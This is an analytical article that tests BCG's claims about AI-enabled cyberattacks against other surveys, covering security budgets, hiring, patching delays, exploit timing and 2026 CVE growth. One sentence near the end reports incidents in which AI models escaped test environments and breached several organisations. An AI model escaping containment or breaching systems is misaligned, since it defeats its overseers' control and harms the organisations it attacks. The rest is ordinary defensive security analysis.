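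There are hints that many of the senior leaders BCG surveyed worked outside security. They put AI-enabled financial fraud at the top of their list of expected threats, and the World Economic Forum found that CEOs are more concerned about fraud, while CISOs worry most about ransomware. In a BCG survey conducted in May 2025 and published that July, CISOs ranked social engineering first among AI-enabled threats, and 62% called it a major or critical concern, according to *AI creates new cyber risks. It can help resolve them, too*, a summary by IADS, an association of department stores. The lists of threats differ, so the comparison is rough. If general executives dominated BCG's sample, its 7% figure may mostly reflect AI projects large enough for them to have heard of.

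### What the evidence supports

By early 2026 most companies in these surveys were using AI somewhere in their defences, often as machine learning inside products they already had. About a third of the large American companies EY surveyed had moved beyond trials, and a similar share of ISSA's respondents said they currently used AI for security. Only a small minority of companies had made AI central to their defence. BCG's figure of 7% is believable for that group, but not for all companies "using AI in defense", the wording at the top of its press release. Small companies may well use less AI than any of these surveys suggest.

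This weakens the contrast that made BCG's report famous. A company counted among the 60% if one leader believed an attacker had used AI, even for a single email, but it apparently needed much more than a single AI tool to count among the 7%. If BCG had counted defence as generously as attacks, its figure would probably have been closer to the World Economic Forum's 77%, and it could have reported that more companies use AI to defend themselves than believe they have faced an AI-enabled attack.

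## Are security budgets flat, and what else slows companies down?

BCG bases its claim that "Budgets are flat" on the finding that 5% of companies had significantly increased their security spending because of AI. Neither its article nor its press release defines "significantly", but Arabian Reseller's story defines it as an increase of more than 75% and counts an increase of 25% to 75% as moderate.

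That story is about the Middle East, but it also says that 3% of African companies reported a significant increase. IT-Online gives the same figure for African companies that had "significantly increased" their budgets because of AI, so both figures probably come from the same survey question. If so, the 75% threshold also applies to the global 5%.

### What a 75% threshold does to the claim

A company that spends $10 million a year on security would have to spend more than $17.5 million the next year to join BCG's 5%. An increase to $17 million would count as moderate, and an increase to $12 million as less than moderate. If the company's budget grew by 12% a year, it would take about five years to reach $17.5 million.

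With a threshold that high, 5% is a surprisingly large share. Even if no other company had changed its budget, the average increase across the survey would have been at least 3.75%. In the Middle East no company passed the threshold, but 56% had a moderate increase, so the average increase there would be at least 14% if none of the others made cuts.

Other figures for the region make this hard to believe. The research firm Gartner (2025) estimated that security spending in the Middle East and North Africa grew by 10.9% in 2025. Both figures could still be right if the biggest spenders raised their budgets by a smaller percentage than the rest. But PwC's *Bridging the gaps to cyber resilience* reports that nearly a quarter of Middle Eastern organisations planned to raise their budgets by at least 11% in 2025, and it would be odd if more than half had then raised them by 25% or more. BCG's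 respondents may have guessed, or Arabian Reseller may have misreported the categories.

BCG's claim is doubtful whether or not the categories are right. If they are right, the 5% leaves out companies that increased their security budgets by half, and if they are wrong, readers can't tell what it leaves out.

### What other surveys found

Three days before BCG published its report, its competitor KPMG announced that security budgets were rising, contrary to BCG's finding. KPMG's *Is a Cybersecurity Boom on the Horizon?* (2025) reported that 98% of security leaders had received a budget increase in the past 12 months. It also said that 54% planned "significant increases of 6% to 10%" over the next two to three years, but didn't specify whether this meant each year or in total.

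The company with the $10 million budget would pass KPMG's threshold by spending $10.6 million. If it spent $11 million, it could count as part of a boom for KPMG and as evidence of flat budgets for BCG.

BCG's own survey of CISOs also contradicts the heading. In August 2026, BCG reported that security spending had grown by 12% in 2025, "well above the expected 7%", and that over 80% of CISOs were continuing to raise their budgets into 2027. A year earlier, however, BCG had said that CISOs expected growth of 9% over the next 12 months, so spending may have exceeded expectations by less than the 7% figure suggests.

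The best support for "flat" comes from an annual survey of American security executives by IANS, a security research and advisory firm, and the recruitment firm Artico Search. Hildreth (2025) reported in *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report* that budgets grew by an average of 4% in 2025, half the previous year's rate and the lowest in five years. Jones (2026) reported in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* that the next survey found budget growth of 5%.

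*AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 55% of companies in the 2026 survey kept their budgets level or cut them, and that median growth was zero. The average still rose because some companies made large increases. Among venture-backed companies, 71% raised their budgets, most often by more than 10%, compared with 52% of publicly listed companies.

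Forecasts of budget growth also disagree. The security company Exabeam commissioned a survey of 750 IT decision-makers, and 74% expected double-digit growth in 2026, as Tarre (2026) reported in *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list*. McKinsey's *AI agents raise cybersecurity stakes* projects growth of about 2.5% a year over three years. The last column of the table applies each growth rate to a $10 million budget for one year.

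| Source | Who answered | Result | $10 million becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, December 2025 | 500 senior leaders | 5% raised budgets significantly because of AI | Over $17.5 million, for those 5% |
| BCG, August 2026 | 302 CISOs | Spending grew 12% in 2025 | $11.2 million |
| KPMG | 310 security leaders at US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion | 98% had an increase | – |
| Hildreth | Security executives | Average growth of 4% in 2025 | $10.4 million |
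| Jones | 500 US security executives | Average growth of 5% in 2026 | $10.5 million |
| Muncaster | Same | Median growth of zero in 2026 | $10 million |
| Tarre | 750 IT decision-makers | 74% expect at least 10% in 2026 | $11 million or more |
| McKinsey | Projection | About 2.5% a year | $10.25 million |

Company size explains some of the disagreement between KPMG and IANS, but probably not all of it. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) covers 355 CISOs at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, about the same size as the companies KPMG surveyed. Their budgets also grew in 2025, but more slowly than the year before. Both surveys could be right if nearly every large company raised its budget but most raised it only slightly.

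Price rises can also use up budget increases. A company that pays 5% more for the same software gets no extra protection. In Security Boulevard's *Survey Sees Drop in Cybersecurity Spending Growth Rates*, Nick Kakolowski, research director at IANS, said that suppliers had raised their prices so much that spending was essentially flat.

Writers also use the word "flat" loosely. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that average security spending in one group of large organisations rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue. That is an increase of almost a third relative to revenue, though different companies may have answered the survey each year.

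Average security spending rose in 2025, by between 4% and 12% in these surveys. The typical American company's budget in IANS's 2026 survey can fairly be called flat. But BCG's 5% figure doesn't show that budgets are flat, and the CISOs BCG surveyed reported strong growth.

### Growing budgets can still be too small

BCG's argument is better than its heading suggests, because a budget can grow every year and still fall behind if the company has more to protect or if attackers improve faster than the budget grows.

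Suppose the cabinet company spends $1 million on security and has 2,500 accounts to protect, or $400 per account. It then introduces AI agents, which each need their own account and raise the total by 30% to 3,250. If the budget rises by 12%, the company has about $345 per account, 14% less than before, so its CISO can truthfully report both a sizeable budget increase and a shortage of money.

BCG wrote in August 2026 that "Budgets are increasing, but complexity is increasing faster." CISOs still have to protect old networks and devices, and now also AI models, agents and AI-written code. BCG didn't measure complexity, so the comparison is a judgement, but a reasonable one.

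The consulting firm Bain goes further, arguing that many large organisations need to at least double their security spending, while most plan increases of about 10% a year. At that rate, doubling would take just over seven years. If Bain is right, a 75% threshold is a sensible test of whether companies are doing enough, and only 5% passed it. But Bain bases its estimate on its experience with clients and, like BCG, sells advice on this subject.

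In EY's survey, 85% of security leaders who use AI for security said their budgets were too small to meet AI-enabled threats, according to Georgia CEO. But the head of almost any department would like a bigger budget, and a single survey can't show whether the shortage is getting worse.

ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT security, audit and governance, has repeatedly asked a similar question. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Have Unfilled Cybersecurity Positions* reports that 53% of ISACA's respondents considered their security budget underfunded in 2025, down from 59% in 2024. That drop doesn't fit a growing shortage of funding, at least up to 2025. But the question covered security in general and came before the powerful hacking models of 2026.

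Companies spend very little of their security budgets on protecting AI systems. Gartner (2026) forecast that the market for this protection would grow by 83% in 2026, to $2.8 billion. That is about 1% of the $247.5 billion that Gartner forecast for all information security that year, according to Software Strategies Blog. Gary Brickhouse, the CISO of GuidePoint Security, said in Alspach's *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027* (2026) that many organisations may not yet be providing extra money to protect AI systems. He expects that to change as executives work out how they want to use AI.

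Larger security budgets may not be enough. Geller (2026) reported in *Companies spending more on cybersecurity but still struggling with AI oversight* that shadow AI remained a problem even as budgets grew. In a survey for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, 78% of technology leaders were increasing their security spending, but the share who said their risk strategy matched their readiness fell from 77% to 72% in a year, according to WisBusiness' *Survey finds cybersecurity investments on the rise amid AI growth* (2026).

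BCG also blames obstacles other than money. Independent evidence strongly supports its claim that hiring is difficult and gives some support to its complaint that products are immature. The evidence on leadership is mixed. There is little evidence beyond BCG's own statements that regulation and the fear of lock-in slow companies down.

### Hiring

BCG found that 69% of companies struggle to hire people who know both AI and security. Other surveys found a similar problem with hiring security staff in general. In KPMG's survey, 53% of leaders called a lack of qualified candidates a serious challenge, and about half had responded by raising pay or training more of their own staff. ISACA found in 2025 that 65% of organisations had unfilled security posts and 55% of security teams were understaffed.

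The unfilled posts are better evidence of a hiring problem than understaffing is. A team can be understaffed because the company won't pay for another person, which is a budget problem. An unfilled post usually means the company has approved the salary but can't find anyone to accept it, although the salary may be too low.

In the Middle East and North Africa, 58% of organisations told the World Economic Forum that insufficient skills were a hurdle to using AI for security, making it the most common hurdle. The Forum had fewer respondents there than elsewhere, but Gartner (2026) described the same problem in Australia. It said the need for security staff who understand AI was worsening an existing shortage, so companies were relying more on outside security firms.

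The talent shortage is older than the current worry about AI. In 2024, BCG found that 59% of CISOs named a lack of talent as a barrier to better security, more than named any other barrier. Companies also contribute to the shortage. In ISACA's 2025 survey, only 29% of organisations were training people from other departments to move into security, down from 41% the year before. Yet 46% of respondents said that more than half of their security staff had come from other fields. The cabinet company might find it easier to train someone from its IT help desk than to hire an expert in both subjects.

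### Immature products and the fear of lock-in

BCG's complaint about early-stage products has some outside support. Jones reported that IANS researchers saw suppliers flooding security teams with new tools, "racing to monetize the AI hype". In Exabeam's survey, companies struggled to justify their AI spending in business terms, and AI is first in line for cuts, according to Tarre's headline. Exabeam sells security software, so it had little reason to invent that result.

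According to BCG's slides, 44% of the CISOs surveyed were waiting for stronger AI governance and clearer value from suppliers before they went ahead. That is roughly the reason for delay BCG gave in December. But the figure combines doubts about the products with doubts about the companies' own rules, and it also comes from BCG.

The data show much less sign that companies fear lock-in. BCG's surveys of CISOs suggest that buyers want fewer suppliers, the opposite of what they would want if they feared dependence above all. By 2026, most CISOs had already reduced their number of suppliers in 18 of the 24 product categories BCG tracks. In 2025, most organisations planned to get new AI features from their existing suppliers rather than from startups.

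BCG describes two opposing fears about buying security tools. If the cabinet company buys a deepfake detector from a startup, the startup may go bankrupt. If it buys one from the large firm that already supplies its email and antivirus software, leaving that firm becomes harder. The CISOs' choices suggest that most of them worry more about the startup, or want less complexity and lower costs.

### Unclear regulation

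BCG says most organisations don't know how to implement the rules regulators have issued or drafted. It gives no figure for this, and there is little independent evidence that confusion about the rules is delaying AI-enabled defence.

Companies take regulation seriously. In an ISACA poll about priorities for 2026, regulatory compliance ranked near the top, at 66%. But rules can also make companies spend more. Gartner (2025) listed growing regulatory pressure among the reasons security spending would stay strong, and BCG's slides list compliance requirements and AI among the causes of the growth in 2025. If a rule forces the cabinet company to report break-ins, its CISO has a good argument for better detection.

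Uncertainty could still delay some purchases. The cabinet company might wait to buy software that learns Anna's habits until its lawyers have worked out how closely the company may monitor employees. NIST's guide to AI and security was also still a draft in November 2026. Both are plausible reasons for delay, but none of the surveys measures how often they stop a purchase.

Companies have trouble putting even their own rules into practice. In EY's survey, nearly every security leader had a framework for governing AI security, but only 20% had made it part of the organisation's culture, according to Georgia CEO. BCG found that only 41% of companies had formal AI governance policies, though that figure appears to come from 70 respondents. These results are about internal policies, so they only indirectly support BCG's point about regulation.

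### Leaders who leave security to the IT department

BCG claims that many executives regard AI as an IT issue, but again gives no figure. Its best-known survey partly contradicts this. In that survey, 53% of senior leaders ranked AI cyber threats among their organisation's top three risks, which they would be unlikely to do if they saw AI as a problem for the IT department.

Evidence from outside BCG's report is mixed. Infosecurity Magazine reported that only 56% of security professionals in ISACA's 2025 survey thought their board prioritised security. 01net reported that 53% of organisations in a late 2025 survey had a board member who led or took part in a cyber risk committee. Boards seem to be paying attention at about half of companies, but neither result shows what executives think about AI.

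In its weekly brief of May 2026, BCG wrote that companies often bring security teams into AI projects late, and that an urgent job can lose priority when one team passes it to another. At the cabinet company, the sales department might launch the customer chatbot and tell the CISO a week later, which a bigger security budget would not prevent.

ISACA's 2026 survey of more than 1,800 security professionals found that 71% of organisations had never rehearsed their response to an AI-related incident (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). Only 3% had mature written procedures for such an incident, and 30% had not started to prepare.

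A basic rehearsal can be cheap. The cabinet company could gather its chief executive, finance director, lawyer, CISO and help desk manager for an afternoon and ask what each would do if a caller with Anna's voice had just changed her login. They might discover that nobody at the help desk is authorised to freeze her account, or that the finance director doesn't know how to stop a payment. The exercise needs people from outside the IT department, so the 71% figure fits BCG's view that leaders leave the subject to IT.

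It also fits a shortage of staff. In the European part of the same survey, 56% of respondents said their teams were understaffed, and a team busy with real incidents may keep postponing drills. The lack of preparation is not limited to AI. Cyber Daily's *Majority of CISOs not ready for the next big cyber attack* (2026) reported that, in a survey for the security company Sygnia, almost three-quarters of CISOs said their organisation would not be completely ready if a cyberattack of any kind happened the next day.

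## Is attack outpacing defence?

BCG says attackers are pulling ahead, but its survey of senior leaders gives figures for only one date, so it can't show whether the gap between attack and defence has grown. In late 2025, its figures for AI-enabled attacks and AI-enabled defence were 60% and 7%, a gap of 53 points. If the figures a year earlier had been 50% and 2%, the gap would have grown by five points, but if they had been 62% and 3%, it would have shrunk by six.

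Repeating the survey would solve only part of the problem, because BCG asked what leaders believed and what their companies had bought. Those answers don't establish how well a company is defended, since it could ignore the alerts from an AI tool it bought, or install every patch within two days without owning one. Outcomes would be better evidence: how soon attackers use a new flaw, how soon companies patch it, how fast intruders spread, how long they go unnoticed, and how many breaches and losses follow. Several organisations have tracked some of these for years, and their figures can show whether defenders are falling behind, but not whether AI is the reason.

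### Breaches and patches in Verizon's data

According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches in its latest yearly study began with an exploited vulnerability. This was the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years. The share was 20% a year earlier, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR*.

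Stolen passwords, which previously ranked first, fell to 13%, partly because Verizon changed its method. It now has a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to get information or access, as the caller with Anna's voice did. This makes the comparison with stolen passwords unreliable, but it is no reason to doubt the rise in exploited flaws.

Mandiant has found software flaws to be attackers' most common way in for much longer. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that exploits began 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the sixth year in a row that they ranked first.

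Companies are also patching more slowly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on that list, down from 38% the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median probably covers only the flaws that companies finished fixing, since nearly three in four were not fully fixed.

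The slowdown seems to come after the first week. Verizon found that 60–70% of these flaws were still open seven days after detection, a share that had changed little in years. Companies that patch promptly may be doing so as quickly as before, while others take longer.

Companies fell behind even though they fixed more flaws. Security Point Break reports that they fixed 63.7 million instances in 2025, about 30% more than the year before, where an instance is roughly one flaw on one machine. But the total number of instances rose 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. If the two counts cover the same kinds of flaws, the share that companies fixed fell from about 17% to 12%. Verizon blames the longer patching time on this growth. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) adds that companies had nearly 50% more flaws from CISA's list to patch. Tenable supplied some of Verizon's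 data, and it sells software for deciding what to patch first.

All of these breaches happened between November 2024 and October 2025, before the surge in flaws found with AI. Verizon nevertheless said in its announcement that AI was shrinking defenders' time "from months to mere hours", but acknowledged that its data predate the latest models. Its figures are good evidence that defenders lost ground on patching in the year before BCG's report, but weak evidence that AI was the cause. Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

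### The exposure window

A patch stops an attack only if the company installs it first. The exposure window is the time during which attackers are using a flaw and the company hasn't yet removed it:

exposure window = time to patch − time to exploit

Criminals first used the flaw in the cabinet company's server five days after it was announced. The company still hadn't installed the patch when it was attacked 14 days after the announcement, so it had been exposed to such attacks for nine days.

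For companies in general, Verizon's patching times can be combined with Mandiant's times to exploit, which are measured from the release of the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average time to exploit as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that attackers used the flaw before a patch existed.

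- Earlier year: 32 − (−1) = 33 days
- Latest year: 43 − (−7) = 50 days

The time between exploitation and patching grew by 17 days, or about half. Slower patching added 11 of those days and earlier exploitation added six. In 2018, a company that patched in 32 days would have finished a month before the average attack.

The 50 days is a rough estimate. Verizon counts from when a company detects the flaw on its systems, which may be some time after the patch came out. Verizon gives a median and Mandiant a mean, which a few extreme cases can change greatly. Suppose attackers first used one flaw 60 days before its patch, and four others 1, 5, 8 and 11 days after theirs. The mean would be −7 days, even though attackers used four of the five only after the patch was available. The median would be five days, which would give a window of 38 days instead of 50.

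Other organisations time exploitation differently. Rapid7 measures how long a published flaw takes to reach CISA's list. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, measures the time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). CrowdStrike starts timing only when somebody publishes working exploit code.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Earlier | Later |
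|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security, on Mandiant | Patch released | First exploitation | −1 day (mean, 2024) | −7 days (mean, 2025) |
| Rapid7 | Flaw published | Flaw added to CISA's list | 8.5 days (median) | 5 days (median) |
| Poireault, on VulnCheck | Flaw published | First evidence of exploitation | 120 days (median, 2025) | 80 days (median, first half of 2026) |
| CrowdStrike | Exploit code published | Exploitation | – | Within 48 hours in 88% of cases (first half of 2026) |

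With VulnCheck's 80 days, the exposure window would be 43 − 80 = −37 days, so the typical company would patch more than a month before the typical attack. But the median doesn't show how many attacks come early, when companies are most likely to be unprepared. VulnCheck found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and attackers used roughly 200 of them within 31 days of publication. A company that took 43 days to patch would have been too late for at least 40% of the 495 flaws.

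The length of the window depends on how it is measured, and by some measures it is zero or negative. The trend is clearer, because time to exploit fell in all three series that allow a comparison.

SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) describes how little time companies can have to patch a flaw before attacks begin. React2Shell, a flaw in a popular set of website-building tools called React, was announced with patches on 3 December 2025, and working exploit code appeared the next day. Two groups linked to China were attacking within 24 hours, and CrowdStrike followed up more than 800 leads at over 80 victims in the first four days. A company that took 43 days to patch, the median Verizon reported, would have finished on 15 January.

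### How fast intruders spread, and when companies notice

CrowdStrike (2026) reported that the average breakout time for criminal intrusions fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. It described the change as a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The cabinet company's attacker took 40 minutes, which is between the two averages.

The difference matters only if somebody is monitoring alerts. At the cabinet company, nobody responded to the alert until morning, so an intruder who needed 48 minutes would have done as much damage as one who needed 29. But staff who could isolate a computer within 35 minutes would have contained the average intruder in 2024, though not in 2025.

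Attacks may also have sped up for reasons other than AI. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand access to another group, often a ransomware gang. Mandiant found that the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware itself, which requires cooperation but no AI. Such handovers featured in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

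CrowdStrike also announced that "AI-enabled attacks" had risen by 89% in a year. In its fuller wording, AI-enabled *adversaries* increased their operations by 89%. If that figure includes everything those groups did, it has the same weakness as the withdrawn MIT Sloan paper, which counted every attack by any gang it classed as using AI.

Trends in detection are mixed. In 2025, 52% of the organisations in Mandiant's investigations found the first evidence of an intruder themselves, up from 43% in 2024. But the median time an intruder went unnoticed rose from 11 days to 14. It was about nine days when organisations found the intruder themselves. When they learned of it from an outsider, it was 25 days, up from 11 the year before.

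Mandiant attributes much of the overall rise to espionage and to North Koreans who get IT jobs under false identities. The median in both groups was 122 days. Detection times also depend on what intruders want, since ransomware gangs reveal themselves by leaving a ransom note. A year with more ransomware could therefore shorten the median without any improvement in defence. Even so, nine days is far longer than a breakout time of half an hour.

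### What happened in 2026

Each publicly recorded security flaw gets a CVE number. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reported on 15 November that the year's total had passed 100,000, more than double the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count as 100,222 on 13 November. A rival count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for 2025.

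VulnCheck says the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has remained at about 1.4%. If that share stays constant, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total doubles. At 1.4%, 48,150 recorded flaws would include about 670 exploited ones, and 97,664 would include about 1,370.

The share has fallen over a longer period, from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). But the number of exploited flaws rose. VulnCheck found 884 in all of 2025 (Garrity, 2026, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026*) and 1,363 by mid-November 2026, an increase of 54% with six weeks of the year left.

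The number of exploited flaws is also a better guide than the share of flaws exploited. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so the total number of recorded flaws can grow, and the exploited share fall, even if software gets no worse and researchers get no better at finding flaws. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and exploitation, never divides one count by the other.

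Much of the increase may have come after June. VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 83 a month, only slightly above the 2025 rate. The other 868 would have come in four and a half months, at about 190 a month. The comparison is rough because VulnCheck may not have counted in exactly the same way both times. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues, had only 674 newly listed flaws by the end of August, so either exploitation grew very quickly in the autumn or the counts differ.

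Google's stricter count of newly exploited flaws also rose, from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month from January to August 2026, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). That is an increase of 71%, although the figure in the article's subheading is "almost 100%". High-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, when they made up 3% of the total.

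Software makers are producing far more patches too. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). But one update can contain hundreds of fixes, so the cabinet company doesn't have 1,400 separate jobs to do. Wilson also points out in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* (2026) that some flaws are much easier to exploit than others, so the number of fixes is a poor measure of risk.

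Smaller software projects have more trouble keeping up. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners use Claude Mythos and other models to look for flaws in important software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review in which VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. If the ledger was up to date, only about 4% of the flaws had a fix.

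Many of those maintainers are volunteers. The curl project, whose free software transfers data between computers, received a wave of reports of flaws, many from researchers using AI. In response, since 26 October it has handled minor flaws in public, where more people can help, and kept only the serious ones private until it has fixed them. More than 90% of the reports in recent years fell below the serious categories. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares this to an economy in which prices rise but output doesn't, because AI multiplies the reports while the capacity to fix flaws stays the same.

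### Evidence that defenders are keeping up

Poireault reports that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck could attribute to AI-assisted discovery by the end of June. That is 1.3%, about the same as for all flaws. One might expect a higher rate if attackers benefited most from AI's ability to find flaws. But with only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. The 1,061 are also a small part of the year's total, so if AI helped find most of that total, VulnCheck's sample leaves out nearly all the AI-found flaws.

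The flaws found through Glasswing look even less dangerous. VulnCheck (2026) noted in July that Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 had become published CVEs and attackers had used one. A successful defensive programme would produce these numbers, but so would a slow one, because attackers can't learn from flaws that nobody has published yet.

Attackers don't seem to be exploiting flaws ahead of publication more often, either. According to VulnCheck, they used 23.6% of exploited flaws on or before the day of publication in 2024, 28.9% in 2025 and 23.4% in the first half of 2026. The number they used within a month of publication also held steady at about 200 in the first half of 2026, while the number of recorded flaws grew quickly.

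In June, forecasters at FIRST, an international association of security response teams, made a similar argument. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that they found the patching burden stays flat if companies patch only the flaws that attackers are using or will probably use soon. They also attributed some of the rise in recorded flaws to GitHub and VulnCheck adding many old ones to the catalogue. But the forecast of 66,000 flaws for the year was far too low, and the number of exploited flaws has grown since June, so their conclusion may be out of date.

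Researchers also disagree about how many of the new flaws are serious. Trend Micro (2026) found that the share rated critical had roughly halved as the total grew. If the total doubled over the same period, the number of critical flaws would have stayed about the same. Google's count of high-risk flaws nearly tripled between January and August. Both findings could be right, because "critical" and "high-risk" are different categories.

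Intrusion counts showed little sign of a surge until the autumn. CrowdStrike's total rose only about 4% in the year to June 2026, after a 27% increase the year before. The new figure includes automated attacks that CrowdStrike used to leave out, so the two increases aren't strictly comparable. CrowdStrike thinks attackers were putting more time into fewer, more complex campaigns. In October, several incident response firms reported much larger increases, though others saw none.

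The falling ransom payments in Verizon's study are good news for defenders, but they don't show that total losses are falling. Ransomware was involved in 48% of breaches, up from 44%, and a gang that receives no ransom can still sell the stolen data. A company that refuses to pay can also lose weeks of production, and Mandiant found that ransomware gangs were deliberately destroying backups, which makes it harder to recover without paying.

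### Whom does AI favour?

BCG believes that AI has increased an advantage attackers already had, and several security companies agree. Tenable wrote that attackers "are winning the race between disclosure and remediation", and CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers called the situation "an AI arms race". An attacker needs only one working flaw and loses little if an exploit fails, while a defender has to deal with every dangerous flaw and can't risk a faulty patch. AI may write an exploit in hours, but the cabinet company would want to test a patch before installing it on the computers that run its saws, and that test has to wait until the factory closes for the weekend.

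Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind the figures on AI-found flaws, thinks that AI currently helps defenders more than attackers, and that the most capable models are more likely to strengthen software than to let attackers find flaws before its makers do. The evidence for this ends in June and covers only the discovery of flaws, not how AI helps attackers with phishing or moving through a network. A company also gains nothing from the discovery of a flaw until it installs the patch.

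Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects defenders to win in the long run, as developers use AI to check code while writing it and software becomes harder to exploit than ever. A developer who removes a flaw before release protects every customer, because the flaw is no longer there for an attacker with an equally good model to find. But deSouza warns that the transition creates a "critical window of risk", because attackers can use the same models on existing software.

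That window could stay open for a long time. Companies keep old machines for decades, and some network devices can't run ordinary security software. Mandiant found that spies had stayed in such devices for nearly 400 days. AI also creates new flaws, and two-thirds of CISOs in BCG's March 2026 survey reported vulnerable code written by AI.

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, that there was a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". The first signatories included Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Coker (2026), in *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*. TechInformed later put the number of signatories at more than 150, including major banks. The letter followed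 incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments and breached several organisations, according to Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*.

The signatories asked every organisation to treat security with the urgency of an incident, ahead of everything except critical business operations. They wanted security companies to make AI-enabled defence available to operators of essential services and help them install it. They said governments should fund defenders who lack staff or money, such as hospitals and water utilities, and AI companies should provide model access, training and money.

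The signatories use "defenders' window" to mean a period in which defenders can get ahead, while deSouza's window is a period of danger. Both descriptions could fit the same months. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders first, but attackers will eventually get comparable models. Until then, many of the flaws that defenders find will remain unpatched. The letter gives no figures to support its forecast, and many of its signatories sell AI or security products. The rise in incidents in October fits the forecast, but AI's role in it is unclear.

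Other specialists think fixing the right flaws first matters more than having the better AI. Tenable argues that companies can't just patch everything faster and should start with the flaws that matter most on their own systems. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) similarly recommends setting priorities by evidence of exploitation, exposure and the likely effect on the business. In June 2026, CISA made this approach mandatory for US federal agencies. Agencies must consider whether attackers can reach the system from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether the attack can be fully automated, and how much control it would give the attacker. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw, compared with Verizon's median of 43 days, and must also check whether an intruder has already got in.

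Google's monthly counts give this view the most support. Zero-days rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026. If Google's total of exploited flaws includes zero-days, the other flaws rose from 2.5 a month to seven, so most of the growth came from flaws that were already known. A company that patches quickly has a good chance against those. Zero-days are harder to defend against because attackers can use them before a patch exists. The company then has to notice the intruder, and at CrowdStrike's average breakout time it has 29 minutes before the intruder reaches a second machine.

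## Would BCG's recommendations close the gap?

One of BCG's recommendations, making AI a regular part of a company's defence, would close the gap as BCG measures it. If every company that plans to deploy AI-enabled defence did so tomorrow, the share that has deployed it would rise from 7% to 95%, but intruders might break in as often as before. A more useful test is whether companies that follow BCG's advice suffer fewer or smaller breaches. BCG's report gives no evidence on this, but other organisations have published some, and BCG changed its own advice considerably in 2026.

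### A mandate and money from the board

BCG wants the board to make AI-enabled attacks a company-wide priority and fund the work. At the cabinet company, the board might give the CISO the authority to stop the saws for an hour to install an urgent patch. Without that authority, the CISO has to persuade the factory manager, who has orders to fill.

Many companies haven't settled who is in charge. When PwC asked leaders who was accountable for managing AI risk, 29% named the technology function, 26% a dedicated AI leader or team, and 17% the CISO. In June 2026 the heads of six security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly published *The AI shift in cyber risk*, in which they urged business leaders to give those in charge of security "authority and resources", much as BCG does.

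The evidence that giving the CISO central authority reduces breaches is thin. In an article accompanying its May 2026 brief, BCG said it had compared several leading companies and found that the best performers gave the CISO this authority. It didn't name the companies, say how many there were, or explain how it had judged their performance. It also didn't report whether weaker companies lacked such a CISO, so the comparison can't show that the authority made a difference.

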